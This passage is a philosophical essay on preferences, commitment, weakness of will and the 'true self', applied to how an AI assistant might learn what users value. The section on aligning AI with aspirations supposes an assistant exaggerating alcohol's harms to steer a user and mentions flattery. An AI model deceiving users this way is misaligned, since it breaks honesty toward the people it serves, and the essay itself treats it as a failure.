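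The philosopher of economics Daniel Hausman thinks that Sen has put the distinction in the wrong place. On Hausman's definition, Jill prefers x to y if she ranks x above y after considering everything she thinks is relevant to how much she values them, including her promises and principles. As Messerli and Reuter explain in *Decisions Against Preferences*, Sen believes that commitments can determine a choice directly, whereas Hausman believes that they do so only through preferences.

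This dispute is partly about what "preference" means. In *Rational Fools*, Sen says that in the usual sense of the word, a person prefers whatever she believes will leave her better off. In that sense, committed action goes against preference by definition. Hausman denies that economists usually mean this, and in his wider sense Adam prefers to take the small apple.

The wider sense of preference accounts for the dinner guest's choice if the options include their circumstances. All things considered, she most prefers taking an apple when another remains in the basket, then going without, then taking the last apple. Adam's anger also makes sense, because he prefers taking the small apple to taking the large one but would rather Ben left him the large one than took it.

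This is a good defence of the claim that people act on their preferences, but it makes the learner's task harder. As in Erna's case, the designer has to know which circumstances matter. If she doesn't, and treats every option on every menu as a separate option to be safe, no two choices can contradict each other. Ten basic options then become 5,110 separate ones across all the menus of two or more. Each appears on only one menu, so the guest's choice at one dinner doesn't help predict her choice at a dinner with a different menu.

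The wider sense also hides why someone ranks one option above another, which an assistant needs to know. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), Sen argues that preferences can depend on the process of choosing, including who does the choosing. He imagines someone who likes mangoes better than apples and won't take the last mango, but would be delighted if somebody pressed it on her. An assistant that knows only that she ranks going without above taking the last mango will clear it away, but if it also knows she is being polite, it will put the mango on her plate.

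Hausman could reply that her full ranking includes being given the mango and places it high. That is true, but the learner can't infer this from her behaviour if nobody has ever insisted that she take a mango. It could infer it if it knew why she holds back. Hausman wants economists to distinguish the factors behind people's preferences, so he need not disagree with Sen about what an assistant should know. He would treat her reason for holding back as one of the factors that explain her ranking, while Sen would treat it as a motive separate from the ranking.

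Sen's 1997 paper also challenges the idea that Jill has finished thinking. People often have to choose before they have reached a judgement. A donkey that cannot compare two haystacks does better to eat from either one than to starve, but eating from the left one doesn't show that it ranks that stack at least as high as the other. Sen still counts the donkey as maximising, because it prefers no alternative to the stack it chose. A learner that treats every choice as the result of a completed ranking will infer a judgement the donkey never made.

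### Pettit on acting for other people's goals

In later work Sen made a more radical claim, that a person can act on goals that are not her own. The philosopher Philip Pettit accepts that commitments can change a person's goals, but he doubts that anyone can set her own goals aside and still act intentionally. If she acts to advance someone else's goal, he thinks, she must have made it her own.

The apple example doesn't settle the disagreement between Sen and Pettit. The guest presumably wants to behave decently and leave something for the others. Those are her own goals, so Pettit can accept everything Sen says about her. Her two choices violate condition α regardless of whose goals they serve.

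Sen, replying to his critics, gives an example that challenges Pettit's view more strongly. A passenger in a window seat is enjoying the sunshine when her neighbour asks her to lower the shade, because the glare is stopping him from playing a computer game. She thinks the game is silly and that he would do better to read a newspaper, but she lowers the shade. Sen says she lets him pursue his goal without adopting it. Pettit would say she has the goal of accommodating her neighbour, and it is hard to see how she could lower the shade on purpose without some such goal.

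Pettit seems right that the passenger has a goal, but Sen is right that it isn't the goal of getting the game played. A learner that saw her lower the shade once could easily confuse the two, because that action fits both accommodating her neighbour and wanting him to play the game. Suppose the neighbour then gives up on the game, takes out a newspaper and asks for some light. She has a reason to raise the shade if she wanted to accommodate him, but not if she wanted him to play the game.

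### Dietrich and List's model of reasons

Franz Dietrich and Christian List, who both work on the theory of choice, have built a formal model that puts reasons where the guest needs them, between the options and the ranking. It works like this:

1. List the properties that options can have. Some belong to an option wherever it appears, such as being an apple. Some belong to the context, such as being at a formal dinner. Others depend on both, such as being the last apple in the basket.
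2. For each context, specify which properties motivate the person there.
3. Replace each option by the bundle of motivating properties that it has in that context, and ignore the rest.
4. Give the person one ranking of bundles, which stays the same in every context. She chooses an option whose bundle ranks highest among those available.

For the dinner guest, two properties are enough: "is an apple" and "is the last one". Assume that both motivate her at every dinner. With one apple in the basket, going without has an empty bundle and apple 1 has the bundle {apple, last}. With two apples, each apple has the bundle {apple}. Her behaviour then follows from a single ranking:

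{apple} > { } > {apple, last}

The first two places explain why she takes an apple when there are two, and the last two explain why she leaves the apple when there is only one. Since apples 1 and 2 have the same bundle, the model implies that she is equally willing to take either. If she always takes apple 1, the designer has to add another property, perhaps that apple 1 is nearer.

This keeps a good deal of what Hausman wanted, because the guest acts on a ranking that already includes her manners. It also leaves the learner far fewer things to rank than if each option on each menu were treated separately. With nine kinds of treat, each of which may or may not be the last on the table, there are 18 bundles, plus the empty one for going without, so the learner has to rank 19 things instead of 5,110. What it sees at one dinner also helps it predict her choices at others. It can predict that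 she will take an apple from a basket of three, even if it has never seen a basket of three before.

Joseph Heath's theory of rule-following, as Messerli and Reuter describe it, combines how much a person wants an outcome with how appropriate she thinks the action is. We can apply this to the 40 dinners above by giving apples one utility and "is the last one" a separate weight. In the dinners with two apples, the utility of an apple comes out at about 1.50. In the dinners with one apple, the total for the last apple is about −2.94, so the weight of being the last one is −4.45. The learner now reproduces both the 5 per cent and the 90 per cent. Its positive utility for apples also correctly reflects that the guest likes them, whereas the single utility of −0.45 implied that she didn't.

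This works only if somebody has thought of the right properties. Sen's two menus fit "is the last apple" and "is the last piece of fruit" equally well. Erna took the only apple when there was an orange beside it, so her rule was against taking the last piece of fruit, not the last apple. A learner can use choices like hers to test the properties on its list, but it can't discover from the two menus that a property is missing. If the guest leaves the apple because the host's child likes apples, the learner will predict well until the guest dines with someone who has no children.

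The model also allows different properties to motivate a person in different contexts, and her choices may not show which ones do. Suppose the guest thinks only about manners when one apple is left, and only about eating when there are two. With the ranking {apple} > { } > {last}, this version fits the same two menus. The two versions differ on whether the guest feels any pull towards the last apple. They might also differ on whether she would take the last slice of her favourite cake. If she weighs manners against taste, she could take the slice if the cake is good enough. If a solitary item makes her think only about manners, she will leave every last slice, however good. Taking the cake would therefore rule out the second version, but leaving it would fit both.

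So the designer has to restrict how motivation can change from one context to the next. If any properties can motivate a person in any context, the model can explain every choice by assuming that she cared only about something the chosen option had and the others lacked. Such a model would also imply that Mara's resolution had stopped motivating her on her seven evenings, but it wouldn't show whether she still held it.

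### Keeping a promise on a sunny day

Sen and Hausman argued mainly from invented cases. Messerli and Reuter tested whether people will say that one option is better and then choose the other, for reasons that don't look like weakness. They recruited 120 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and kept the 115 who finished the survey. Each participant read one of three stories, assigned at random.

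In two of the stories, the participant has agreed to help an acquaintance or a colleague move furniture at ten the next morning. The day turns out warm and sunny, and at eight some friends call to suggest going to a lake. Participants rated the value of each option from 0 to 10, all things considered and regardless of what they would decide, and then said what they would do. In the third story, a control, they chose between a week at the beach and a trip to a city.

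In each story, about 31 per cent of those who said they would help with the furniture had rated the lake higher. The pattern of answers differed significantly from the control in both cases (p = 0.013).

Messerli and Reuter worried that people might have rated only the fun of the lake and left out the unpleasantness of letting someone down. So they repeated the two furniture stories with 98 new participants and first told them to consider every positive and negative aspect. In the story about the acquaintance, 36.6 per cent of those who chose to help had rated the lake higher than helping. In the story about the colleague, 26.3 per cent had.

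These percentages cover only the people who chose to help, and the groups are small. If the stories had roughly equal numbers of readers, each percentage represents at most about a dozen people in the first study and 18 in the second. The choices were also hypothetical. Messerli and Reuter say they know of no reason why people's real choices would systematically differ from their answers in this case, but a wish to seem dependable would be one, and some people who said they would carry furniture might have gone to the lake instead.

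A defender of Hausman could object more specifically to how the second study explained overall judgements to participants. Its example was a trip to Europe, weighing relaxation and good food against jet lag, homesickness and a missed meeting. Nearly all of these affect how pleasant the trip is for the traveller. A participant who followed the example closely might have rated how good each day would be *for her*, which is Sen's sense of preference and not Hausman's. The ratings would then show that people keep promises even when doing so is worse for them, which Hausman never denied. Messerli and Reuter describe their experiment as a first step towards settling the dispute, which seems about right.

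It is also unclear whether to call the people who chose the furniture akratic. If their ratings express what they judged best, they meet the usual definition of akrasia. Messerli and Reuter accept this and call them strong-willed, because a sense of obligation moved them rather than lust or sloth. If the ratings left out the obligation, these people may have judged it best to keep the promise once they took the obligation into account, in which case they aren't akratic.

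A learner has to handle both these people and Mara. In both cases, a person says one thing is better but does another. A designer thinking of Mara might have the learner trust the statement and treat the behaviour as a lapse. But the same rule would treat the furniture movers' kept promise as a mistake, and an assistant that followed it would ring the colleague to cancel. Regret wouldn't reliably separate the two cases either, because, as Messerli and Reuter note, someone who keeps the promise may hate having missed the lake.

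## Values a person holds but does not act on: the unwilling addict and Huckleberry Finn

A learner could not tell Mara's lapses from the furniture movers' kept promises without identifying which of a person's conflicting motives reflects what she values. Philosophers have studied this question mainly as part of the problem of free will, because people often feel unfree when they act on a motive they wish they didn't have.

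### The unwilling addict

Most of the debate goes back to Harry Frankfurt's essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Gary Watson reprinted it in *Free Will* (1982) with two responses, one by himself and one by Charles Taylor.

Frankfurt imagines two men with the same drug addiction, who both always give in to the craving. One hates being an addict and tries everything he can think of to resist. The other has never asked himself whether he wants to act on the craving.

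Frankfurt explains the difference by what each man wants his own desires to be. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take the drug. A second-order desire is a desire to have a first-order desire. Frankfurt is most interested in second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular desire to move her to act. Lecture notes from Pomona College illustrate this with his example of a doctor who wants to feel his patients' craving in order to understand them, but doesn't want to take the drug. The doctor has a second-order desire but no second-order volition, because he doesn't want the craving to move him to act.

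The unwilling addict wants to take the drug and also wants to refrain, and he has a second-order volition that the desire to refrain should win. In Frankfurt's terms, he identifies with that desire and withdraws from the other, so he can sensibly say that the force making him take the drug is not his own. Frankfurt also describes a second addict, who has no second-order volitions. He calls anyone like this a wanton, including animals and very young children. A third addict is willing and delighted with his addiction.

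All three men take the drug at every opportunity, so a learner that sees only those choices will give them the same reward function. The unwilling addict also struggles, but Frankfurt allows that the wanton too may want both to take the drug and to refrain. The wanton might flush his supply down the toilet in the morning, when his aversion is stronger, and buy more at night, without ever caring which desire wins. Even with a fuller record of his behaviour, an observer could easily mistake this for the unwilling addict's struggle.

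A defender of the preference account could accept most of this so far. Frankfurt writes that second-order volitions express evaluations only in the sense that they are preferences, and that a person may form them capriciously. Like Sen's meta-rankings, they are preferences about preferences, and a designer could in principle add them to the model.

### Watson and Taylor on valuing

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, objects that a higher-order desire is only another desire. Suppose Mara wants a drink and wants that desire to lose, but also wishes she were less strict with herself, which is a wish about her second-order volition. If a desire gained authority from being of a higher order, the wish to be less strict would represent her, at least until she formed a view about that wish. Watson thinks adding orders of desire only adds more competing desires. A person could also be a wanton about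 her second-order desires, not caring which of them prevails.

Frankfurt anticipated the regress. He thought a person could end it by identifying decisively with one of her first-order desires, because such a commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves no further question open. Watson replies that this is arbitrary if it only means refusing to ask about still higher-order desires. If the commitment does settle the matter, the commitment is what counts and the orders of desire are irrelevant. He adds that people mostly commit to courses of action. On Sunday, Mara was probably thinking about what to do in the coming week, not about which of her desires should move her.

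Frankfurt developed the idea further in *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), as Smith and Sayre-McCord (2014) note in *Desires and Beliefs*. He compares a person making a commitment to someone adding up a column of figures. She could keep checking the total forever, but it isn't arbitrary to stop once she is confident that another check would give the same answer. Similarly, a person commits wholeheartedly when she has no reservations and expects further reflection to turn up none.

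This is a decent answer to the charge of arbitrariness, but the comparison with arithmetic is imperfect. A column of figures has a correct total whether or not anyone is confident about it, whereas Frankfurt doesn't require a desire to be worth having before someone can identify with it. The willing addict could therefore be as wholehearted as anyone.

Watson's own proposal separates valuing from wanting. He gives the example of a squash player who is losing badly and has an urge to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. The player sees no value in injuring his opponent, not even a value that other considerations outweigh, but he wants to do it anyway. Watson also contrasts two men who abstain from sex. One has decided that celibacy makes for the most fulfilling life, and regards what he gives up as a real loss. The other thinks his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil,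 and doesn't see abstaining as a loss.

Watson holds that a person has two systems that overlap but need not match. Her valuational system is the set of considerations that, together with her factual beliefs, leads to her judgements about what to do, all things considered. Her motivational system is whatever moves her to act. He suggests that her values are the principles and ends that she would describe, in a cool and honest moment, as making for a good and defensible life. On this view, the unwilling addict values abstaining, but her motivational system leads her to take the drug.

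Watson admits that this distinction is hard to draw in terms of behaviour, because valuing something involves wanting it, at least in the right circumstances, and wanting something means being disposed to try to get it. But he also thinks that a person who is never inclined to act on a value she professes, even when the occasion is right, doesn't hold that value. Mara's three dry evenings therefore support her claim to value not drinking on weekdays, but don't prove it.

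Taylor adds that people judge some desires to be unworthy of them. He distinguishes a "simple weigher", who compares how attractive the options are, from a "strong evaluator", who also judges desires as higher or lower, noble or base. Someone who chooses to swim before lunch would happily do both at once if she could, so her desires conflict only because of timing. Rescheduling would not remove the conflict for someone who refuses to do something cowardly, because avoiding cowardly acts is part of being courageous.

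Taylor's example is a man addicted to over-eating. He may think his addiction degrades him and long to be someone whose appetites obey his higher aspirations. Or he may simply want to lower his cholesterol and climb the stairs without getting out of breath. If somebody invented a pill that removed every health risk of over-eating, he would have no reason left to hold back in the second case, but he would still have one in the first.

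Taylor accepts that someone could be mistaken about which description fits him. His talk of degradation, for example, might come from a childhood fear of punishment. Taylor thinks strong evaluations are judgements, so a person can get them wrong. He also argues that people can't simply choose them. Jean-Paul Sartre had described a young man torn between staying with his ailing mother and joining the French Resistance, and thought that only a choice without reasons could settle the matter. Taylor replies that if choosing gave the two claims on the young man their force, he could escape the dilemma by cancelling one. He can't, which suggests that he discovered these claims rather than created them.

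Neither Watson nor Taylor explains where a person's evaluations come from. Watson criticises Frankfurt for overlooking people conditioned to want what they want, like the citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. He acknowledges in a footnote that the same objection applies to his own account.

### Davidson and Holton on weakness of will

Mara seems akratic when she drinks, but some philosophers have doubted that akrasia is possible. Davidson, in *How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?* (1970), presents the difficulty as three claims that all look true:

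1. If a person wants to do one thing more than another and believes she is free to do either, she will do the first if she does either of them intentionally.
2. If she judges it better to do one thing than another, she wants to do it more.
3. People sometimes intentionally do what they judge to be worse.

By the first two claims, Mara will abstain if she judges that abstaining is better and believes she is free to do it, which seems to rule out the third claim. Davidson keeps all three by distinguishing a conditional judgement, about what is better in light of all the considerations a person knows of, from an unconditional judgement that one option is better. He compares this with how someone can accept that a falling barometer makes rain likely and still not conclude that it will rain. Mara can likewise judge that her reasons taken together favour abstaining, and still conclude unconditionally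 that drinking is better. She is irrational, because she breaks the principle that a person should act on the judgement supported by all their reasons, but she doesn't contradict herself.

The usual objection to Davidson is that he doesn't allow for the most flagrant cases, in which someone thinks without qualification that she should put the glass down and drinks anyway. Watson can allow for these, because he rejects the second claim if wanting something "more" means desiring it more strongly. If Davidson is right, Mara's behaviour does reveal a judgement that drinking is better, as the preference account says. But an assistant would need to know her other judgement, the one based on all her reasons, which has no effect on what she chooses on the evenings when she drinks.

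Davidson also noticed that akrasia doesn't always lead people towards pleasure. He describes a man who is comfortable in bed when he remembers that he hasn't brushed his teeth. The man decides that, all things considered, staying there would be better, because missing one night will do no harm and getting up will spoil his sleep. Then he gets up and brushes his teeth anyway. An observer who assumes that people lapse only towards comfort would wrongly infer that he thought it better to get up.

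In *Intention and Weakness of Will* (1999), Richard Holton argues that philosophers have misapplied the term "weakness of will", which he takes to mean giving up a resolution too readily. A resolution, for Holton, is an intention a person forms to resist desires she expects to have later. If a woman thinks she ought to stop smoking but has never resolved to stop, she is akratic but not weak-willed when she lights a cigarette. Mara would be weak-willed but not akratic on any evening when she talked herself out of her resolution before pouring the drink. Watson describes a similar case, in which a desire "colours" a person's judgement only while the desire lasts.

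Holton's account gives a learner something more definite to look for, because people often announce their resolutions. But the learner would still have to judge whether a person revised a resolution too readily. If Mara's sister turns up on Tuesday with news of her engagement, it may be reasonable for Mara to revise her resolution and have a glass with her, while a dull day at work is a worse excuse. A learner that knows only that Mara made a resolution and broke it can't tell whether she was weak.

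### Discarding distorted choices

Ostapiuk (2022), in *Weakness of will. The limitations of revealed preference theory*, points out that weakness of will can't exist if choices always show what is best for a person. Ostapiuk uses Holton's work to propose that when a person's intentions conflict with her desires, economists should treat her intentions as showing what she really wants.

Thomas Schelling, who studied how people try to control themselves, was less sure that anyone could choose between a person's conflicting wishes. Ostapiuk recounts Schelling's example of Captain Ahab, who begs not to be burned as the blacksmith brings a hot iron to the stump of his leg. The crew hold him down, and afterwards he seems glad to be alive, but by then he is no longer in pain. Schelling said he didn't know how to decide whether the hour of agony was worth it, even if Ahab had asked for the iron beforehand.

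In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel try to stay as close to choices as they can. They record each choice with its ancillary conditions, features of the situation that may affect what a person picks but wouldn't matter to someone choosing for her, such as the order of dishes on a menu. Roughly, one option counts as better for her than another if she never picks the second when the first is available. If she sometimes picks one and sometimes the other, her choices don't rank them. An economist can then discard choices made under conditions that gave her a false impression of her options, and check whether the remaining choices rank the options. In earlier work on addiction, Bernheim and Rangel had suggested that certain cues can put an addict into a "hot" state in which she takes the drug regardless of her preferences.

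Suppose the bottle was on the kitchen counter on eight of Mara's ten evenings, and she drank on seven of those eight. On the other two evenings it was in a cupboard, and she abstained. Since she chose each option at least once, the full record doesn't rank them. If the sight of the bottle is a distorting cue, we discard the eight evenings when it was on the counter, and the remaining two imply that abstaining is better for her. Suppose also that her disapproving sister was staying with her on exactly the three evenings when she abstained. If we instead discard those three evenings because of social pressure, the remaining seven imply that drinking is better for her.

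Bernheim and Rangel wanted to use evidence from psychology and neuroscience to decide which choices to discard. This could work well when someone misreads a label or can't remember the options. It is less clear how a brain scan could show that a bottle in plain view distorts Mara's choice but a sister's frown doesn't, unless we already had a view about which influences were legitimate. Edelman and colleagues make the general point that such corrections bring in outside judgements. They add that the corrections work only by discarding bad evidence, which doesn't tell us what the person cares about.

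Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden make a deeper objection in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016). They argue that economists who correct preferences in this way imagine a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Correcting for the shell's mistakes is supposed to reveal the inner agent's consistent preferences. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden see no good evidence that people contain such an agent. A man in a cafeteria might take cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is, without making an error of reasoning on either day. He may just fancy whatever he sees first, in which case removing errors can't reveal what he "really" prefers.

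This objection is strongest where little is at stake, as with the cake. But Mara has told us what she thinks about weekday drinking, so an assistant that takes her resolution seriously only has to assume that she meant what she said. That is a much more modest assumption than a hidden self with complete preferences, though it leaves open whether the assistant should always act on it.

### Huckleberry Finn's conscience

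An exercise in the Pomona notes is to think of someone who wishes he didn't have his first-order desires, but would be freer acting on them than on his second-order ones. The hero of Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* may be the best-known example. Huck, a boy from a slave-owning town in Missouri, is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. As they near what they think is free territory, Huck's conscience begins to trouble him. He thinks that by helping Jim he is robbing Jim's legal owner, Miss Watson, who never did Huck any harm. He decides to turn Jim in, and sets off in a canoe to do it.

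Jim calls after Huck that he is the only friend Jim has. Two armed men looking for runaways then stop the canoe and ask whether the man on the raft is white or black. Huck tries to tell them the truth, can't do it, and says the man is white. He then lets them believe there is smallpox on board, so they stay away. Afterwards he feels he has done wrong and despises his weakness, but he reflects that he would have felt just as bad if he had given Jim up.

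Jonathan Bennett brought the episode into moral philosophy with *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974). On Bennett's reading, Huck's principles and all the reasons he can state favour turning Jim in, and only his sympathy for Jim counts against it. He acts on his sympathy, which is fortunate because his principles are terrible. Bennett compares Huck with Heinrich Himmler, who, he says, felt some sympathy for the victims of the SS but overcame it for the sake of his principles. Bennett concludes that people should sometimes use their sympathies to check their principles, although he doesn't think sympathy is always right.

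Huck's case has much the same structure as the unwilling addict's. A motive defeats his resolution, and afterwards he is ashamed and wishes it hadn't. By Frankfurt's test, he disowns his friendship with Jim just as the addict disowns his craving. A learner that had a good model of lapses and heard Huck explain his principles would conclude that he values returning escaped slaves to their owners. Economists who discard distorted choices could find plenty of grounds to discard this one, since Huck was frightened, upset, very young, and talking to men with guns. Plain revealed preference, despite its faults, would at least show that Huck helps Jim.

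Watson says that upbringing can leave people with attitudes that sound like values but aren't. For example, a man may feel that divorce is wicked even though he no longer sees any reason to stay married. Huck's conscience may be such an attitude, in which case Watson could deny that Huck values turning Jim in. But the man in Watson's example has reached his own judgement against what he was taught, and Huck hasn't. If asked in a cool and honest moment, Huck would probably say that a decent boy would have turned Jim in. Watson's account therefore seems to imply that Huck values turning Jim in, unless we assume that longer or better reflection would have changed his mind.

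Scanlon suggests that a desire may also count as a person's own because of its role in his life or its relation to his other desires, whether or not he freely adopted it. Huck's concern for Jim meets this test well because it shapes how he treats Jim day after day. But an addict's craving can shape his life just as thoroughly, so we would still have to decide which kinds of role count.

Later in the novel, Huck writes a letter telling Miss Watson where Jim is. Then he remembers his time with Jim on the river, tears up the letter, and decides he will go to hell. He still believes that helping Jim is wrong, but he now seems to want to act on his friendship, which makes him a willing helper by Frankfurt's test. This is a good example of someone identifying with a desire he judges to be bad, and it shows how far Frankfurt's account can differ from Gary Watson's.

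Nomy Arpaly thinks Bennett gives Huck too little credit. In *On Acting Rationally against One's Best Judgment* (2000) and later work, she argues that people can respond to good reasons without recognising them as reasons. Huck has spent weeks with Jim and has seen him joke, worry, and miss his wife and children. Huck has in effect noticed that Jim is a person like himself, although he never draws that conclusion in words. So when he can't turn Jim in, he is responding to what makes turning him in wrong, even though he hasn't revised his stated judgement in light of what he has seen.

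Arpaly's more everyday example is Emily, who has always believed that she should take a doctorate in chemistry. In graduate school she becomes restless, sad and unmotivated in response to real features of the programme, which doesn't suit her. But she never takes these feelings into account when she thinks about what to do. One day she gives in to them and leaves, believing she is being weak. Arpaly thinks Emily acts more rationally by leaving than she would by following her judgement, because her feelings reflect good evidence that she ignored in reaching that judgement. An assistant that hid job advertisements from Emily to protect her declared goal would also be ignoring that evidence.

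The scene on the river fits both Bennett's and Arpaly's readings, but what a learner should expect from Huck depends on which is right. If he was moved only by affection for Jim, nothing follows about how he would treat a stranger who had escaped from another owner. If he was responding to Jim's humanity, he might well help the stranger too.

Emily's case also suggests a partial test for separating good lapses from bad ones. If her restlessness is a response to the programme, it should fade when she moves to a laboratory that suits her, but Mara's craving probably comes back at seven o'clock whatever she learns about alcohol. A learner that saw people in enough different situations could look for motives that change with relevant facts. But someone has to say which facts are relevant. Mara's craving may respond reliably to the price of wine or to how tired she is, but that wouldn't make it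 a better guide than her resolution.

### The true self in the eye of the observer

Most readers feel sure that the addict's real self wants to stop and that Huck's real self wants to help Jim. Both act against their declared commitments, so the structure of their motives can't explain why readers side with the addict's commitment but against Huck's. An obvious explanation is that readers think drug addiction is bad and helping Jim is good.

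George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe tested this kind of explanation in *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014). In their first study, participants read about people whose behaviour had changed for better or worse, and judged how far the new behaviour reflected each person's true self, or who they really were deep down. Participants were more likely to see the true self in the good behaviour. The second study used behaviour that liberals and conservatives evaluate differently, and participants' own values influenced which behaviour they attributed to the true self. In the third study, participants tended to see the true self in behaviour they considered good, whether a belief or a feeling had produced it.

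One of Knobe's examples is a Christian called Mark, who believes that homosexuality is wrong and teaches other people to resist same-sex attraction, but is himself attracted to men. Under Frankfurt's theory, we would look at Mark's own attitude towards his attraction. Newman, Bloom and Knobe's findings suggest that liberal observers would tend to see the attraction as the real Mark, and conservative observers the belief.

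The tendency seems to be widespread. Julian De Freitas and colleagues, in *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self in Misanthropes and Three Interdependent Cultures* (2018), found it in Russia, Singapore and Colombia as well as the United States, and even among Americans with a low opinion of people in general. But these studies measure what people say about strangers after reading short descriptions of them. Someone who has known Mark for twenty years might rely much less on her own values when judging him. The studies also don't show that observers are wrong. If addiction is bad for people, and most people who are addicted agree, an observer who treats drug-taking as a lapse will usually be right about them.

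It also matters who is judging. When Mara identifies her real self with what *she* thinks is good, she roughly follows Watson, who takes her values to be her own judgements of what is worthwhile. The problem arises when somebody else substitutes his idea of the good for hers.

A developer could easily build this substitution into a machine. Suppose a company asks 100 people to label which parts of users' behaviour are lapses, and trains a system on the majority's answers. The system may learn to treat Mark's teaching as the lapse if most of the labellers are liberal, or his attraction if most are conservative, even though Mark's life is the same in both cases. The labels might also look reliable even if the labellers had misunderstood Mark, because people who share the same values will agree with one another.

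A language model that sorted the cases without labellers could still have this problem, because it would have learned about lapses and values from text people wrote. A safer design would give more weight to what Mark says and let him correct the result. That protects him from other people's values, but it doesn't help with Huck, whose account of himself is misleading.

### Aligning AI with aspirations

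Some researchers propose that AI systems should follow people's aspirations rather than their actual preferences. In the workshop paper *Position*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue that human preferences often reproduce the failures people say they want to escape. They describe much late-night scrolling as individual akrasia that companies have designed their products to exploit, and deny that it reveals a preference for anxiety or lost sleep.

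They propose replacing people's combined preferences with a "floor" that AI systems should never fall below. The system's objective is competence, which means solving the user's actual problem. Accuracy, honesty and lawfulness are constraints on how it may do so. The system can't break a constraint to get a better result, and it declines if it can't help without breaking one. Above the floor, it should adapt to local conventions and to legitimate differences in values, such as how much weight a culture gives to family or to independence.

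The floor rules out some tempting ways to help people keep their resolutions. An assistant judged only by outcomes might discover that Mara drinks less if it exaggerates how much one glass of wine damages her liver. Kazeev and Phan treat this benevolent deception as the counterpart of flattery, which deceives people to win their approval rather than for their own good. Their system may choose what to emphasise, as an honest doctor would, but may not make things up. This constraint seems right for anyone who thinks they know which of Mara's motives deserves support.

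Their evidence that people fall short of their own values is more mixed. They cite estimates that about 80 per cent of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, while about 30 per cent of adults believe that physical punishment is necessary. The two figures count different groups, but they suggest that many parents hit their children without thinking they have to, which is the kind of gap the proposal depends on. Another of their examples is that about nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt say people commonly get jobs through personal connections, but this shows what respondents think happens rather than what they want or value.

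Kazeev and Phan also want AI systems to reject majority views such as the condemnation of same-sex relationships. But people state those views openly, and many regard them as part of how one ought to live. Mark's belief is a clear example of such an aspiration. So Kazeev and Phan need a way to decide which aspirations count, as well as a preference for aspirations over behaviour. The experiments on the true self suggest that people tend to decide this by what they themselves approve of.

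Kazeev and Phan have a serious answer to this objection. They concede that their defence of the floor comes from within one tradition, but say that each part of the floor has an external benchmark. Accuracy depends on the facts, competence on outcomes, honesty on what the system itself represents as true, and lawfulness on whether rules apply predictably. None of these depends on what most people prefer. The answer works best for accuracy, since a vaccine works or fails regardless of survey results.

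The floor works less well for the values they most want to exclude. They note that hitting one's own children is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions, so lawfulness doesn't rule it out there. Accuracy requires a system to report that hitting harms children, and a competent system will advise against it if the parent's goal is a healthy child. If the parent's goal is obedience, the system must also judge which goal matters more, and the four parts of the floor don't supply that judgement.

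Huck's case is harder still for Kazeev and Phan. His declared aspiration and his legal duty were both to return Jim. Kazeev and Phan say that they value the rule of law as predictability, which doesn't mean obeying every unjust statute, so their system might be free to refuse to help the slave-catchers. But it could not have told them that the man on the raft was white, because it may never assert what it represents as false. If it had refused to answer, the slave-catchers would probably have gone to look. One can still think it better for AI systems never to lie, given how rare such situations are and how many worse reasons there are for lying, but in this case the rule would probably have led to Jim's capture.

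For most users, the harder problem will be one like Mara's. On Sunday she says she wants to go a week without drinking, and on Tuesday she asks the assistant to order wine for delivery within the hour. The assistant can be accurate, honest, lawful and highly competent whether it places the order or reminds her of what she said on Sunday. Kazeev and Phan say that the user's goal sets the standard of competence, and that where the goal itself is contested, choosing it is a legitimate trade-off between values.

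## Commitments made in a hard choice between two careers

Mara had already made her resolution when she poured a drink on Tuesday, so a learner could miss it. Ruth Chang thinks that in some choices the person has not yet made the commitment that will settle the matter, so there is nothing yet for a learner to miss. Her usual example is choosing between becoming a lawyer and a philosopher.

Suppose Leila has a place at law school and a place on a doctoral programme in philosophy. She cares about both the financial security that law would give her and the intellectual excitement that philosophy would. She has thought about it for months, and neither career seems better for her overall.

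### The small-improvement argument

One explanation is that the two careers are equally good for Leila, in which case she might as well toss a coin. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, rules this out with an argument that goes back at least to Ronald de Sousa in 1974. Applied to Leila, it runs:

1. Law is neither better nor worse than philosophy as a career for her.
2. Law with an extra £500 a year is better than law without it.
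3. Law with the extra £500 is still not better than philosophy.
4. If law and philosophy were equally good, anything better than law would also be better than philosophy.
5. Better-paid law is better than law but not better than philosophy, so law and philosophy are not equally good.
6. So none of the three usual relations (better, worse and equally good) holds between them.

Some philosophers, including Joseph Raz, concluded from such arguments that the options can't be compared. But a dismal job at a failing law firm would clearly be worse for Leila than a good career in philosophy, and it would be odd if the two careers stopped being comparable once the law job became decent.

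Chang therefore proposes a fourth relation, parity. On her account, the difference in value between two options can have a size and a direction. If one option is better, the difference has both, and if they are equally good, it has neither. If they are on a par, the difference has a size but favours neither option. This can happen when two things are very different in kind but similar in overall value, like an original but undeveloped essay and a solid but dull one that both deserve a B.

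Parity is not transitive. A law career with better pay is on a par with a philosophy career, and the philosophy career is on a par with the original law career, but the better-paid law career is better than the original. A learner that gives each option a single number can't represent this, because one number is always greater than, less than or equal to another.

People choose careers too rarely to provide much data, but Chang makes the same argument about lemon sorbet and apple pie. Suppose a diner chooses 100 times between each pair among sorbet, plain pie and pie with cream. She takes sorbet over plain pie 50 times, sorbet over pie with cream 50 times, and pie with cream over plain pie 99 times. The Boltzmann rule fits these choices best when sorbet's value is halfway between the values of the two pies. It predicts that she will choose sorbet over plain pie, and pie with cream over sorbet,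 68 per cent of the time each, and pie with cream over plain pie only 81 per cent of the time.

A designer could fix the predictions by assuming that the diner's tastes vary, so that she strongly prefers sorbet on half the evenings and pie on the other half. That model fits all 300 choices, but it implies that on each evening one dessert was better than the other. We can't tell from the choices whether that is true or whether the desserts were on a par throughout.

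### Committing and drifting

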